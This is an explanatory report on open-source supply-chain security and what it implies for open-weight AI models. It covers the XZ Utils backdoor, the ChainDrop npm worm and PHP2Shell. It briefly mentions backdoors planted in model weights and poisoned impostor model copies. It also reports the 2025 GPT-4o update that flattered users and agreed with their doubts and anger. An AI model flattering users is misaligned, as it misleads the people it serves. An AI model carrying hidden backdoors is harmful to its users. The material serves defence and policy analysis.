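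Tidelift pays maintainers to look after packages its customers use. FOSSlife reports that in Tidelift's 2023 survey of maintainers, 60 per cent considered themselves unpaid hobbyists and 44 per cent were the only person maintaining their project. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports the results of the next survey, which more than 400 maintainers answered in mid-2024. Only 16 per cent of respondents were unpaid and wanted no money. About a fifth received income from Tidelift itself, so the true share of unpaid maintainers may be higher. But the survey also gives a hobbyist's package the same weight as Linux, which companies like Intel and AMD employ programmers to work on.

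Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22 per cent of maintainers had quit a project and another 36 per cent had considered it. Competing demands from work and life were the most common reason, followed by loss of interest and burnout. Inadequate pay ranked lower, at 38 per cent, so better pay would keep some of these maintainers but not all.

### OpenSSL and the money that followed Heartbleed

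When Google and Codenomicon found Heartbleed in 2014, OpenSSL had one full-time developer, Stephen Henson. He approved well over half of the changes to more than 450,000 lines of code and earned around $20,000 a year. *Economics of Free Software* (2014) reprints an account by Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, that puts donations at about $2,000 a year. OpenSSL's foundation also sold support and consulting, though it had never taken in more than $1 million in a year, so the donations were not the whole budget, as people sometimes claim. The paid work did less for security than the income might suggest, because customers tended to want new features rather than maintenance.

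In the week after the announcement, about 200 people gave about $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. Marquess said the project needed half a dozen full-time employees, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*.

Larger sums came on 24 April, when the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, among them Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. The Linux Foundation reported that the initiative paid Henson and another OpenSSL maintainer, Andy Polyakov, and that the team held its first meeting in 15 years. The initiative also supported the software that synchronizes computers' clocks, which was maintained mostly by a couple of people.

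The initiative clearly helped OpenSSL, but it could only help projects that somebody had identified as important. OpenSSL received $550,000, about a third of the money that went to eleven named projects. The initiative approached the maintainer of bash, a program for typing commands into a computer, only after researchers had found a serious flaw in it. XZ Utils, a compression tool with one tired maintainer, was not among the eleven, though it soon proved very important.

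The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has since replaced the initiative. It offers tools that any project can use, such as Scorecard, which rates a project's security practices. Paid maintainers in Tidelift's survey were 55 per cent more likely to follow such practices, although companies may prefer to pay for projects that are already well run. Only about 40 per cent of all respondents had heard of the frameworks, which volunteers working alone have little time to study.

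### Bug reports written with AI

Since 2025, maintainers have also faced a flood of AI-generated reports. Curl, which used to pay for vulnerability reports, began to receive ones that a chatbot had made up. In his talk, Stenberg dissects one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that had never happened. Reading such reports took so much time that curl ended the payments on 1 February 2026.

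Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that the junk had almost disappeared. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the rate was already more than double that of earlier years. Of these reports, 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Curl had stopped paying for reports shortly before, which may have driven away the people sending junk. But maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg, in what he called an unscientific poll, that they saw the same trend, so better AI tools were probably the main cause.

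Good reports are harder to handle than bad ones because someone has to understand each one and decide whether the flaw is dangerous, which Stenberg says takes hours to days. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from around nine messages a month to roughly 70. If each takes one working day, the workload has grown from less than half a full-time job to more than three. The real workload is lower because some messages are only enquiries, but few projects have three people to spare. Linus Torvalds said in May that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", because different researchers ran the same tools and reported the same flaws.

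Curl accepted no security reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. Google suspended its rewards for reporting flaws in open-source software from 1 October after a rise in invalid reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

Centrum.cz also describes an experiment in which a Microsoft and GitHub system searched six open-source projects and flagged 9,791 possible problems. The companies, rather than the maintainers, removed duplicates, had software sort the rest and had security specialists check what remained. The maintainers received 99 reports, each with a proposed fix, and had resolved 55 of them by 15 November. Without this sorting, they would have had to read about a hundred entries for every one worth sending.

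The same imbalance affects contributions of code. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of submitted code changes are low quality or AI-generated, and close to a third on projects with more than 50 contributors. These estimates are impressions, and they combine bad code with AI-written code that may be fine. Still, maintainers of the large projects now rank burnout as their greatest worry about AI-assisted work, ahead of code quality. Three in four maintainers use AI tools to help check submissions.

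Donors have again responded with funding. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from donors including Anthropic and OpenAI, and at least five new coalitions formed within about two months to help projects repair flaws. But *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from writers at the ACM, a computing society, that many projects still lack reliable funds for upkeep.

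### XZ Utils

An overworked maintainer is also a security risk, because offering help may be the easiest way to get malicious code into a trusted project. The clearest case is XZ Utils, a set of file compression tools that many versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin had maintained it since the 2000s. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs the attack from public emails and code.

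In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement, and several more followed. The next April, after Collin had accepted four of them, a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that he was too slow. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained a related version. Collin apologised, said his resources were too limited and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

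The complaints got harsher in June. Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and asked people to remember that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of the month Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

The complainers' addresses appear almost nowhere else on the internet. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* says people widely believe they were fakes, created to push Collin into accepting a second maintainer. It adds that real users quite often put the same kind of pressure on maintainers, which helps explain why Collin did not find the emails suspicious.

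By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code directly, and according to The Intercept (2024) nobody else had to approve it. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a first official release, and a few days later redirected the results of a free Google service that tests open-source programs for bugs, so that Jia Tan received them. In July Jia Tan switched off part of that testing, which may have been innocent but would also have helped someone preparing a backdoor.

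Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, hiding it in files that looked like damaged samples for testing the compression software. Such files are normal in a project like this, and nobody reads them because they are not text. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release archive, the bundle that Linux distributors download, contained a script that extracted the hidden code and built it into the finished program. The script was not in the project's public code repository.

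The attack targeted the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The program does not use XZ itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it in a way that loaded XZ indirectly. Someone with the right key could then have run any command on an affected server without logging in. Jia Tan urged distributions to adopt the new version. Developers of another component had independently proposed a change that would cut the connection between XZ and the login program, and they adopted it on 5 March, which left the attacker little time.

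Andres Freund, a developer who says he is not a security researcher, noticed that logins on his test system were using too much computing power. Failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both problems to XZ and at first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy. He warned the distributions on 28 March and the public the next day. Debian immediately went back to an older version. The backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux.

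Openness helped the attacker at almost every stage. A stranger could join without showing identification, Collin's exhaustion was visible on a public mailing list, and the attacker could read how the distributions had connected XZ to the login program. But the attacker's most important hiding places, the test files and an archive that differed from the public code, were parts of the project that people could not easily read.

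Openness also helped once Freund had noticed the slow logins. He could follow the problem from program to program, compare the archive with the repository and publish his analysis for others to extend. Within days, Cox had posted a history covering two years of the campaign. But Freund's first clue was a half-second delay that he could also have noticed in a closed program, and a more careful attacker might have avoided it. The backdoor lasted about a month, compared with two years for Heartbleed, but we can't infer from one lucky discovery how many other backdoors remain unnoticed.

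Closed development would have kept out a stranger called Jia Tan, but not every attacker. In 2020 intruders planted a backdoor in updates to Orion, a closed-source network-management product from SolarWinds. Thousands of customers, who had no source code to compare with the updates, installed them over several months.

### ChainDrop

Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project. In August 2026 attackers reached hundreds of packages in a day, by stealing accounts instead of earning trust. They took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) explains how the worm they released, ChainDrop, spread:

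1. The attackers published new versions of keyv and related packages with a malicious script inside. npm lets a package run a script before it installs, so the victim had only to install one.
2. The script searched the victim's machine for passwords and access keys, including keys to AI services such as Claude and Gemini.
3. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to every package that the key could publish and released new versions of them.
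4. Anyone who installed one of those packages could pass the worm on in the same way.

The worm also left files in code projects that would run when a programmer opened the project in certain editing tools. ITPro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* reports that the security firm Aikido counted 1,381 poisoned versions of 444 packages. Another firm, StepSecurity, counted 2,212 versions of the same number of packages, perhaps because its count continued for longer. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the packages' combined use in its headline. That figure covers a normal month's use, including repeated downloads by automated systems. It does not measure how many machines received a poisoned version, which was presumably far fewer.

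The malicious versions of keyv carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* points out that the record was accurate, because the attackers had put their code into the real project and used its real publishing system.

Outsiders could watch the attack happen because every new package version on npm is public. An automatic monitor at Elastic raised the alarm on the morning of 4 August. But openness had also helped the attackers make the worm. In May, the group behind an earlier version had published its source code, and researchers believe that several people copied it before it was removed.

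### Model files, copies and the software that runs them

The supply chain for AI models has the same weak points, plus some of its own. The simplest attack hides an ordinary malicious program in the model file. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a Python file format. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and those instructions can run any command. Someone who loads a poisoned file may therefore give an attacker control of the computer before even using the model. F5 Labs researchers quoted by Help Net Security say that attackers have hidden malicious programs in model files, and they warn against treating a model hub's automatic scans as a guarantee of safety.

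Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face created, is a good solution to this problem. It stores only the numbers and a description of their arrangement, so loading the file doesn't run any code. Like the sandbox in a web browser, it protects people who know nothing about the publisher. However, it protects only against code, and ProjectDiscovery and Pillar Security planted their backdoors in the numbers. Some models also come with their own program for running them, and a user who allows it to run is trusting the publisher as much as with Pickle.

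Impersonation is harder to prevent. On npm, a package with an unfamiliar name may look suspicious, but model hubs are full of legitimate copies. People shrink a model to fit on a laptop, or fine-tune it for a language or a job, and publish the result under a name that includes the original's. An attacker can publish a poisoned copy in the same way. The original developer's signature doesn't help users tell the two apart, because shrinking a model changes the file, so a legitimate copy also fails the check. The person who made the copy has to sign it as well, and the user then has to decide whether to trust that person.

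The last link is the software that loads a model and answers requests with it. This software is often open source, and it depends on the same registries and maintainers as other software. ChainDrop searched for keys to PyPI, the Python package registry, which AI developers use heavily. A company that has carefully verified its weights can still lose both the weights and its customers' data to a tampered package in the program that runs the model.

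### What the checks can establish

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature to confirm where it came from before testing how it behaves. If a model has no signature, they advise recording its integrity as an open risk. This advice suggests that unsigned models are still common. The attacks on XZ and keyv show how much signature checks and behavior tests would each add.

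| Check | XZ Utils | ChainDrop | Tampered AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or provenance | Passes, because the attacker was an official maintainer | Passes, because the attacker used the project's real publishing system | Exposes an altered copy of a signed file, but not a fault planted before the developer signed it |
| Scan for malicious code | Unlikely to help, because the code was new and disguised as test data | Raised an alarm on the first day | Can find programs hidden in the file, but not behaviour hidden in the weights |
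| Rebuild from the public source and compare | Exposes the difference, because the extra script was only in the archive | Reproduces the malicious package, because the attackers had changed the source | Impossible for an open-weight model |

The last row shows the greatest difference between software and models. After the XZ attack, the Linux distribution Arch switched to building the program from the public repository, which removes the place where the attacker hid the script. Curl makes its releases reproducible, so anyone can build one and check that it matches, and it bans unreadable binary files from its code. An open-weight model consists almost entirely of such files. Outsiders lack the data to rebuild it, and even retraining a fully open model would probably not produce identical weights.

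Registries can also do some of the checking for everyone. In 2024 CISA asked platforms that distribute models to work towards the security principles it had helped write for package registries. It named five registries that were taking steps in line with them, including npm, and ChainDrop spread through npm two years later. npm has begun to hold each new package for 5 to 15 minutes while software scans it. According to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, in September the scan missed a worm whose exact file had been public since May. Aikido, which found the worm, sells a competing kind of protection, but an exact match with a known file is the easiest thing for a scanner to catch. Scanning is still worth doing, since it raised the first alarm about ChainDrop at Elastic.

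Signatures made before a file reaches the hub would also let users detect changes after a break-in at the hub itself, such as the one Hugging Face suffered in July 2026. The signatures help only if users check them, and a lone developer trying out models at home probably won't.

### When one company pays for everything

Most well-known open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, come from companies with large budgets, so they do not rely on unpaid maintainers as OpenSSL did. A finished model also needs less maintenance than a program, because its weights stay the same and nobody has to review changes from outsiders. That closes the route that Jia Tan used, but an employee or an intruder could still tamper with the training, and outsiders would have much less chance of reconstructing what had happened than Cox had with XZ.

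The weakness of this arrangement is that the company can stop whenever its interests change, as Meta has with its most advanced models. People who downloaded Llama can keep using it and volunteers can keep adapting it, but they can't expect Meta to keep fixing old versions or to release a better one.

An abandoned open-weight model is harder to continue than abandoned open-source software. If Collin had abandoned XZ, any competent programmer could have continued it on a home computer, starting from the same code. A group that took over an open-weight model could fine-tune it, but would usually have neither the data nor the money to train a successor. A popular model may therefore lose a large paid staff within a year and have nobody able to replace them.

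When a developer withdraws a closed model, its customers lose it, even if they have spent months testing it for a particular job. Owners of an open-weight copy can keep using it and choose when to replace it. But the copy stays the same while attackers learn new ways to trick it. Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies to watch for new misuse techniques and to keep defences around the model that they can update quickly, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. A large firm can assign staff to this, but a school or small clinic that installed the model because it was free probably can't, and the company that trained the model has no obligation to help.

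## How fixes reach users, and why published models cannot be recalled

Running an old AI model is similar to running an old website. Others may already have fixed its flaws, but a fix protects only the people who install it.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

A software flaw usually goes through five stages. A programmer introduces it, somebody finds it, the program's maintainers hear about it, they write a fix, and users install the fix. Linus's law is about the middle stages. Attackers can keep using the flaw until users install the fix, which is often the slowest stage. Some popular sites were still vulnerable to Heartbleed two months after the fix came out.

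Log4Shell, a flaw in the open-source library Log4j, took much longer to clear up. Java programs use Log4j to record events. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature that let a log entry contain an instruction to fetch something from another computer. Programs routinely log text that strangers send them, such as the name of a visitor's browser, so an attacker could send an instruction that made the server download and run the attacker's code. An employee of Alibaba's cloud business reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, and the developers released a fix just over two weeks later. The fix was incomplete, and they had to release three more versions before the end of the year.

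Installing the fix was harder than writing it, because many owners didn't know they had Log4j. Google researchers counted more than 35,000 affected Java packages. Only about 7,000 used Log4j directly, and the rest used it through another component. In July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer. The board also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though victims often had no duty to report it.

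### The design choice behind PHP2Shell

In October 2026 a similar problem hit PHP, the language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Both come from the way PHP stops a request that has gone wrong.

PHP limits how much memory each request can use, and when a request reaches the limit, PHP abandons it and jumps to a clean-up routine. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) traces the first flaw to this old design. The jump can happen while PHP is partway through building a record of the visitor's data. The clean-up routine treats the record as complete, so it reads any leftover bytes in that part of memory as genuine data. An attacker who uses up the memory at the right moment and controls the leftover bytes can take over the program.

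The second flaw is related. One PHP process answers many requests in turn, and after a fatal error it could keep a reference to memory from an earlier request. A later request could then use that memory for something else.

This code has been public for many years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, the flaws go back to version 5.4, released in 2012. But each line looks reasonable on its own, and the danger is visible only to someone who considers every point at which the jump might happen.

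### Two years of knowledge and the role of AI

The best account of the delay is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), by the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays many of the language's developers. In 2024 the French security firm Quarkslab audited PHP. While fixing one of the problems the firm had reported, a developer noticed the first signs of the memory flaw. The team suspected that an attacker could use it but found no concrete way to do so, and other problems with a clear impact took priority.

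The team also disagreed about the fix. One option would have broken existing websites, another would have made it easier to knock a server offline, and a third would have required changes to many extensions written by outsiders. The security team decided by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a "structural failure" and says the team is moving to majority decisions. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action in 2024, which is harsher than the Foundation's own account of competing fixes that never reached website owners.

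Money was part of the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* reports that the Foundation has one full-time employee, its director, and 14 contractors who mostly work part-time. But a larger staff would still have had to choose between a safe fix and a compatible one, and even a well-paid team might have stalled if it needed everyone's agreement.

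On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began a new audit as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack with the same cause as the 2024 problem, and OpenAI independently reported that cause on the same day. Tom's Hardware credits the discovery to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and wrongly dates it to the week of 19 October. A human developer had found the underlying weakness two years earlier. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the security consultant Daniel Card says that Calif's researchers used an AI model but that a human decided where to look.

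AI seems to have mattered most in turning a suspected weakness into an attack. Wiz, a security company, was among those that reported ways to exploit the flaw. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell*, its researchers say that exploiting it took a chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could manage, and that advanced AI models made this much easier. The PHP team had no working attack in 2024, when it gave the problem a low priority. Maintainers can no longer take much comfort from not knowing how to exploit a flaw. However, AI does not find everything. The Foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the discoveries to the later reports.

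### The leak and the first attacks

The developers released a fix 71 days after Calif's report. They planned to publish it on 22 October, and gave Linux distributors and some other companies the patch in advance so that everyone could update at once. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online on 20 October, along with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, and the developers moved the release to 21 October.

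Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake. Early on 21 October Chainguard, a company that packages software for businesses, released files containing the fix before the official announcement. Attackers can use a fix to find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, even in closed software. But Microsoft can write and distribute a Windows fix itself, whereas an open project with many independent distributors has to trust all of them with the secret, and a mistake by any one of them can reveal the flaw early.

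Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix, on a decoy server it runs to study attackers. More attempts followed in the twelve hours before the release. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions soon afterwards. Nobody knows how the first attacker learned of the flaw, and Amazon could not say whether the early attempts would have worked on real servers. The Foundation's director said that nobody had reported exploitation before the fix came out. If she meant successful break-ins, her statement is consistent with Amazon's evidence.

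### Servers without an official fix

The developers released fixed versions of PHP 8.2, 8.3, 8.4 and 8.5. They no longer support version 8.1 or older versions, but according to the PHP project's *News Archive* (2026), the flaws were so serious that the team also published small source-code patches for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. To use these patches, an owner has to build PHP from source or get a patched build from a distributor.

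Tom's Hardware reported, without giving a source, that 73 per cent of PHP installations were on unsupported versions. It also listed 8.1 as a supported version, which the PHP project's announcement contradicts. Several security firms made their own measurements, and the figure depends heavily on what they counted. Modat scanned 4.4 million PHP services (programs that answer requests from the internet) the day before the release, according to its *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 &amp; CVE-2026-109619)* (2026). Censys, which scans the internet continuously, found far more services, and IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports Censys's count for 26 October. Greig reports a count of internet addresses by VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files.

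| Source | What it counted | Share on unsupported versions |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | PHP installations, with no source given | 73% |
| Modat | Services that showed their version | About 79% |
| Censys, in IT-Administrator | Services that showed their version | About 56% |
| VirusTotal, in Greig | All addresses that appeared to run PHP | At least 15% |

The measurements make 73 per cent plausible but don't confirm it, because 57 per cent of services in the Censys data did not show their version. The true share on unsupported versions would be about 23 per cent if all of those services ran supported versions, and about 80 per cent if none did. The safest conclusion is that more than half of the services that show their version run one that the PHP project no longer supports.

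Some Linux distributors and paid support companies repaired unsupported versions, even very old ones, often without changing the version number, so the scans count some protected servers as vulnerable. One Debian developer published repaired packages for versions as far back as 5.6. Owners still had to learn about these packages and install them.

People who could update easily did so quickly, and then updates slowed. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that owners updated about 4.3 million services on each of the first two days after the release. By 26 October the daily number had fallen to about 346,000. Nearly 75 per cent of the services on PHP 8.5 were safe by then, compared with just under half on 8.2 and 8.3. About 32.4 million services were still vulnerable, and owners could fix only 8.8 million of them by simply installing an official release. Four days later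 29.6 million were still vulnerable, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Many website owners stay on old versions of PHP because upgrading takes work. Moving from PHP 7 to PHP 8 can require changes to a website's own code, and the person who wrote that code may have left years ago. Customers who rent space on a shared server had to wait for their hosting company to update. The most common version on the internet is 7.4.33, with about 6.7 million services. The number of unsupported installations will grow again when support for PHP 8.2 ends on 31 December 2026.

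### How much damage the delay did

Millions of servers were exposed, but attackers had confirmed success against only a few in the first three weeks. ITPro reports that most of these were firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks. The main reason seems to be that the attack is hard to carry out. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes a researcher who cites address space layout randomization, a protection that changes where a program's code sits in memory each time it runs. An attacker has to get past it remotely, and most of the published attack programs did not work reliably.

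Some early reports of break-ins were also wrong. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Palo Alto's researchers withdrew a claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency. The same article says the security firm Trail of Bits had a private attack program, which the firm's chief executive said worked against ordinary configurations. The low number of reported break-ins therefore doesn't show that unpatched servers are safe, since a skilled attacker would have reason to hide a break-in.

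The first repair was not enough either. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes another flaw that became public two days after the October release. The PHP team judged it unlikely to affect many sites and left it for the next regular update. That update, on 19 November, fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities in PHP 8.5 alone, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Another followed four days later, which *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) links to the original attack. Publicity and AI tools had led many more people to examine the same code, so the later discoveries don't show that PHP got worse. But site owners had to update again after each one.

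### Closed products with the same delay

Palo Alto's firewalls suggest that openness is not to blame for all of this. They are closed commercial products, but they contain PHP, an open project, and so had its flaw too. Customers can't replace the PHP themselves and have to wait for Palo Alto to supply an update. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls in four countries.

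Windows had a similar delay in 2017. In March Microsoft fixed a flaw in the way Windows shares files, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an attack that used it. On 12 May a worm called WannaCry used the same attack to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. By then the fix had been available for supported versions of Windows for two months. Microsoft released a public fix for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, only after the worm struck. The missing XP fix explained few of the infections, since the security firm Kaspersky found that nearly all the infected machines ran Windows 7, which was still supported.

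Closed companies also leave known weaknesses unfixed. ProPublica reported in 2024 that a Microsoft employee, Andrew Harris, had spent years warning colleagues about a weakness in the company's login software. Some argued that it was not a security flaw, or that the fix would inconvenience customers. The Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds attack later used the weakness. The Microsoft case became public through Harris, by then a former employee, whereas the PHP Foundation itself disclosed the PHP team's two years of indecision.

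The delay therefore depends more on who controls installation than on whether the code is open. The Firefox browser is open source, and most copies update themselves within days. Windows is closed source, but in 2017 many organisations chose when to install its updates and put them off. Control over installation varies far more among AI models than among software, because a hosted model has one installation that matters, while a downloaded model may have millions.

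### Changing a hosted model and recalling a downloaded one

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas and agreed with users' doubts and anger. OpenAI later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably made the model more eager to please. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good. After complaints, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day, and users did not have to do anything.

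Closed hosting made the fix fast, but it had also delivered the faulty version to hundreds of millions of people who had not asked for it.

Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If a similar fault were found in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version and take down the old one. Removing the files from the main websites would make them harder to find, but people who had already downloaded them would still have their copies and could share them again.

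*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional". A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it can't make an open-weight model closed again. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Z.AI has commercial reasons to play the problem down, which makes its agreement more persuasive.

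Like published models, published software can't be recalled. PHP's developers can't delete version 7.4 from the servers that still run it. But an unpatched web server mainly endangers its owner and the site's users, and the owner usually wants to fix it. A fraudster may want an old model because its protections are weak, and won't switch to the next version however much it improves.

### Flaws that pass to derived models

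A flaw in a popular open-weight model also reaches the models built from it. Suppose a developer publishes a model that can reveal private data when given a certain kind of prompt. A software company fine-tunes it for customer service, a volunteer shrinks the company's version to run on cheaper machines, and a travel agency installs the result. All three versions may have the flaw, and the travel agency may not know which model its version came from.

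When the original developer publishes a repaired model, existing copies don't change. The company has to fine-tune again from the new weights, the volunteer has to shrink the new version, and the agency has to install it. If each has a 60 per cent chance of doing its part, the fix has only about a 22 per cent chance of reaching the agency. These percentages are invented, but any fix that depends on several parties each acting voluntarily will fail to reach many users. Tse and colleagues point out that a hosting company can give everyone a fix at once, while updates to an open-weight model work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. They also warn that when many products share a few base models, one flaw can cause many of them to fail in the same way.

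Log4j spread through software in a similar way, but programmers had better tools for dealing with it. A program normally keeps a list of the packages it uses, and software can check that list against a database of known flaws and often replace the bad version automatically. A fine-tuned model usually contains an altered copy of the original's weights, so there is no separate part to replace. Some developers publish only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that a program loads on top of the original model. Users can then replace the original model, but the adjustments were calculated for the old weights and may work badly, or not at all, with new ones.

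### Why models rarely get small patches

The PHP team could release small fixes for three abandoned versions because programmers can read a patch, see which part of the program it affects and apply it to an older copy. A model has no such part to repair, so fine-tuning it to stop recommending a dangerous dose of a drug may also make it refuse harmless questions about the drug or give worse advice about a similar one. Casper and colleagues note that it is hard to remove or substantially change what a model has already learned.

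The developer could still publish only the difference between the old and new weights, which would sometimes make the download smaller. But users could not read that difference to check what else it changed, so they would have to test the whole model again. Hirundo's edit to Qwen3-Coder resembled a patch, and it too needed new tests on ordinary coding tasks. Developers therefore correct most faults in the next model, along with many other changes.

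Replacing a model takes more work than installing a PHP update. A clinic that uses a model to summarise patients' letters would need to check that the new version runs on its machines and that the licence still allows the clinic's use. If it had fine-tuned the old model on its own records, it would have to fine-tune the new one too, which is possible only if it kept the records and the settings. Staff would then have to compare new summaries with old ones, because a prompt that worked well before may produce something different. The change from PHP 7 to PHP 8 came with a list of what had changed in the language, but nobody can write a complete list of this kind for a model.

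Updating the filters and instructions around a model is a quicker fix. OpenAI, for example, changed ChatGPT's instructions before restoring the model's earlier version. But each user of a downloaded model has to hear about the fault and apply the fix, so these updates spread as slowly as any other patch.

### Keeping a version that works

Supporters of open models reply that users benefit from controlling their own updates. A clinic that dislikes a new version can go back to its old file the same afternoon, whereas ChatGPT's users in April 2025 had to wait for OpenAI to restore the earlier version. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users after many of them protested. Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API can choose a dated version that does not change, but only until OpenAI retires it.

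Keeping an old version makes sense where the main danger is an unexpected change. A program that sorts a clinic's letters and never receives text from strangers will probably do no worse next year than it does today. Updating it could easily introduce more errors than it removes, so the clinic is right to test the new version before switching.

The argument for keeping a model that has been tested and does its job is weaker where attackers can send it any input, because they keep learning new tricks. Many of the millions of site owners still using PHP 7.4.33 presumably also had a tested version that worked. Keeping it looked sensible in 2024, but in October 2026 it left them searching for an unofficial fix.

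Software has a partial answer in long-term support, where a developer or a paid company keeps fixing an old version's security flaws without changing its features. Customers of such companies could get fixes for PHP versions as old as 5.5. An equivalent for AI would be a promise to keep repairing a particular set of weights for several years, with published tests showing that its ordinary behaviour had not changed much. A company could sell that service for an open-weight model without the original developer's permission, if the licence allows changes. It would have to test each repair much more widely than a PHP patch, and customers would still have to install the repairs.

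## How later changes to a model weaken its safeguards

Anyone who adapts someone else's work can break part of it without noticing. Openness gives everyone the right to make changes, including people who don't know what every part is for. The best-known case in software also involves OpenSSL and happened some years before Heartbleed.

### The Debian error

In 2006 Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the OpenSSL package in the Linux distribution Debian, wanted to get rid of some warnings about OpenSSL's random number generator. They came from Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors. The generator mixes unpredictable data into a pool and makes encryption keys from the result. Some of that data came from memory that no program had filled, which is normally a bug but did no harm here.

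Roeckx traced the warnings to two nearly identical lines of code and disabled both. One only mixed in leftover memory, so removing it was safe, but the other added all the unpredictable data to the pool. With both disabled, the only thing that varied between runs was the process ID, a number that Linux gives each running program, which normally went no higher than 32,768. A Debian computer could therefore make only about 32,768 different keys of a given type and size, and an attacker could compute them all in advance and try each one.

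Roeckx had quoted both lines on a mailing list for OpenSSL developers, said he did not know how removing them would affect the generator, and asked for advice. An OpenSSL developer replied that he favoured removing them if it helped with debugging. He seems to have meant a temporary change for testing, while Roeckx was preparing a package for every Debian user. Debian made the edit only in its own copy, so the people who knew the code best never reviewed it as a patch. Testing did not reveal the fault, because the keys worked and each one looked random. Only someone who compared keys from many machines would have noticed the repeats.

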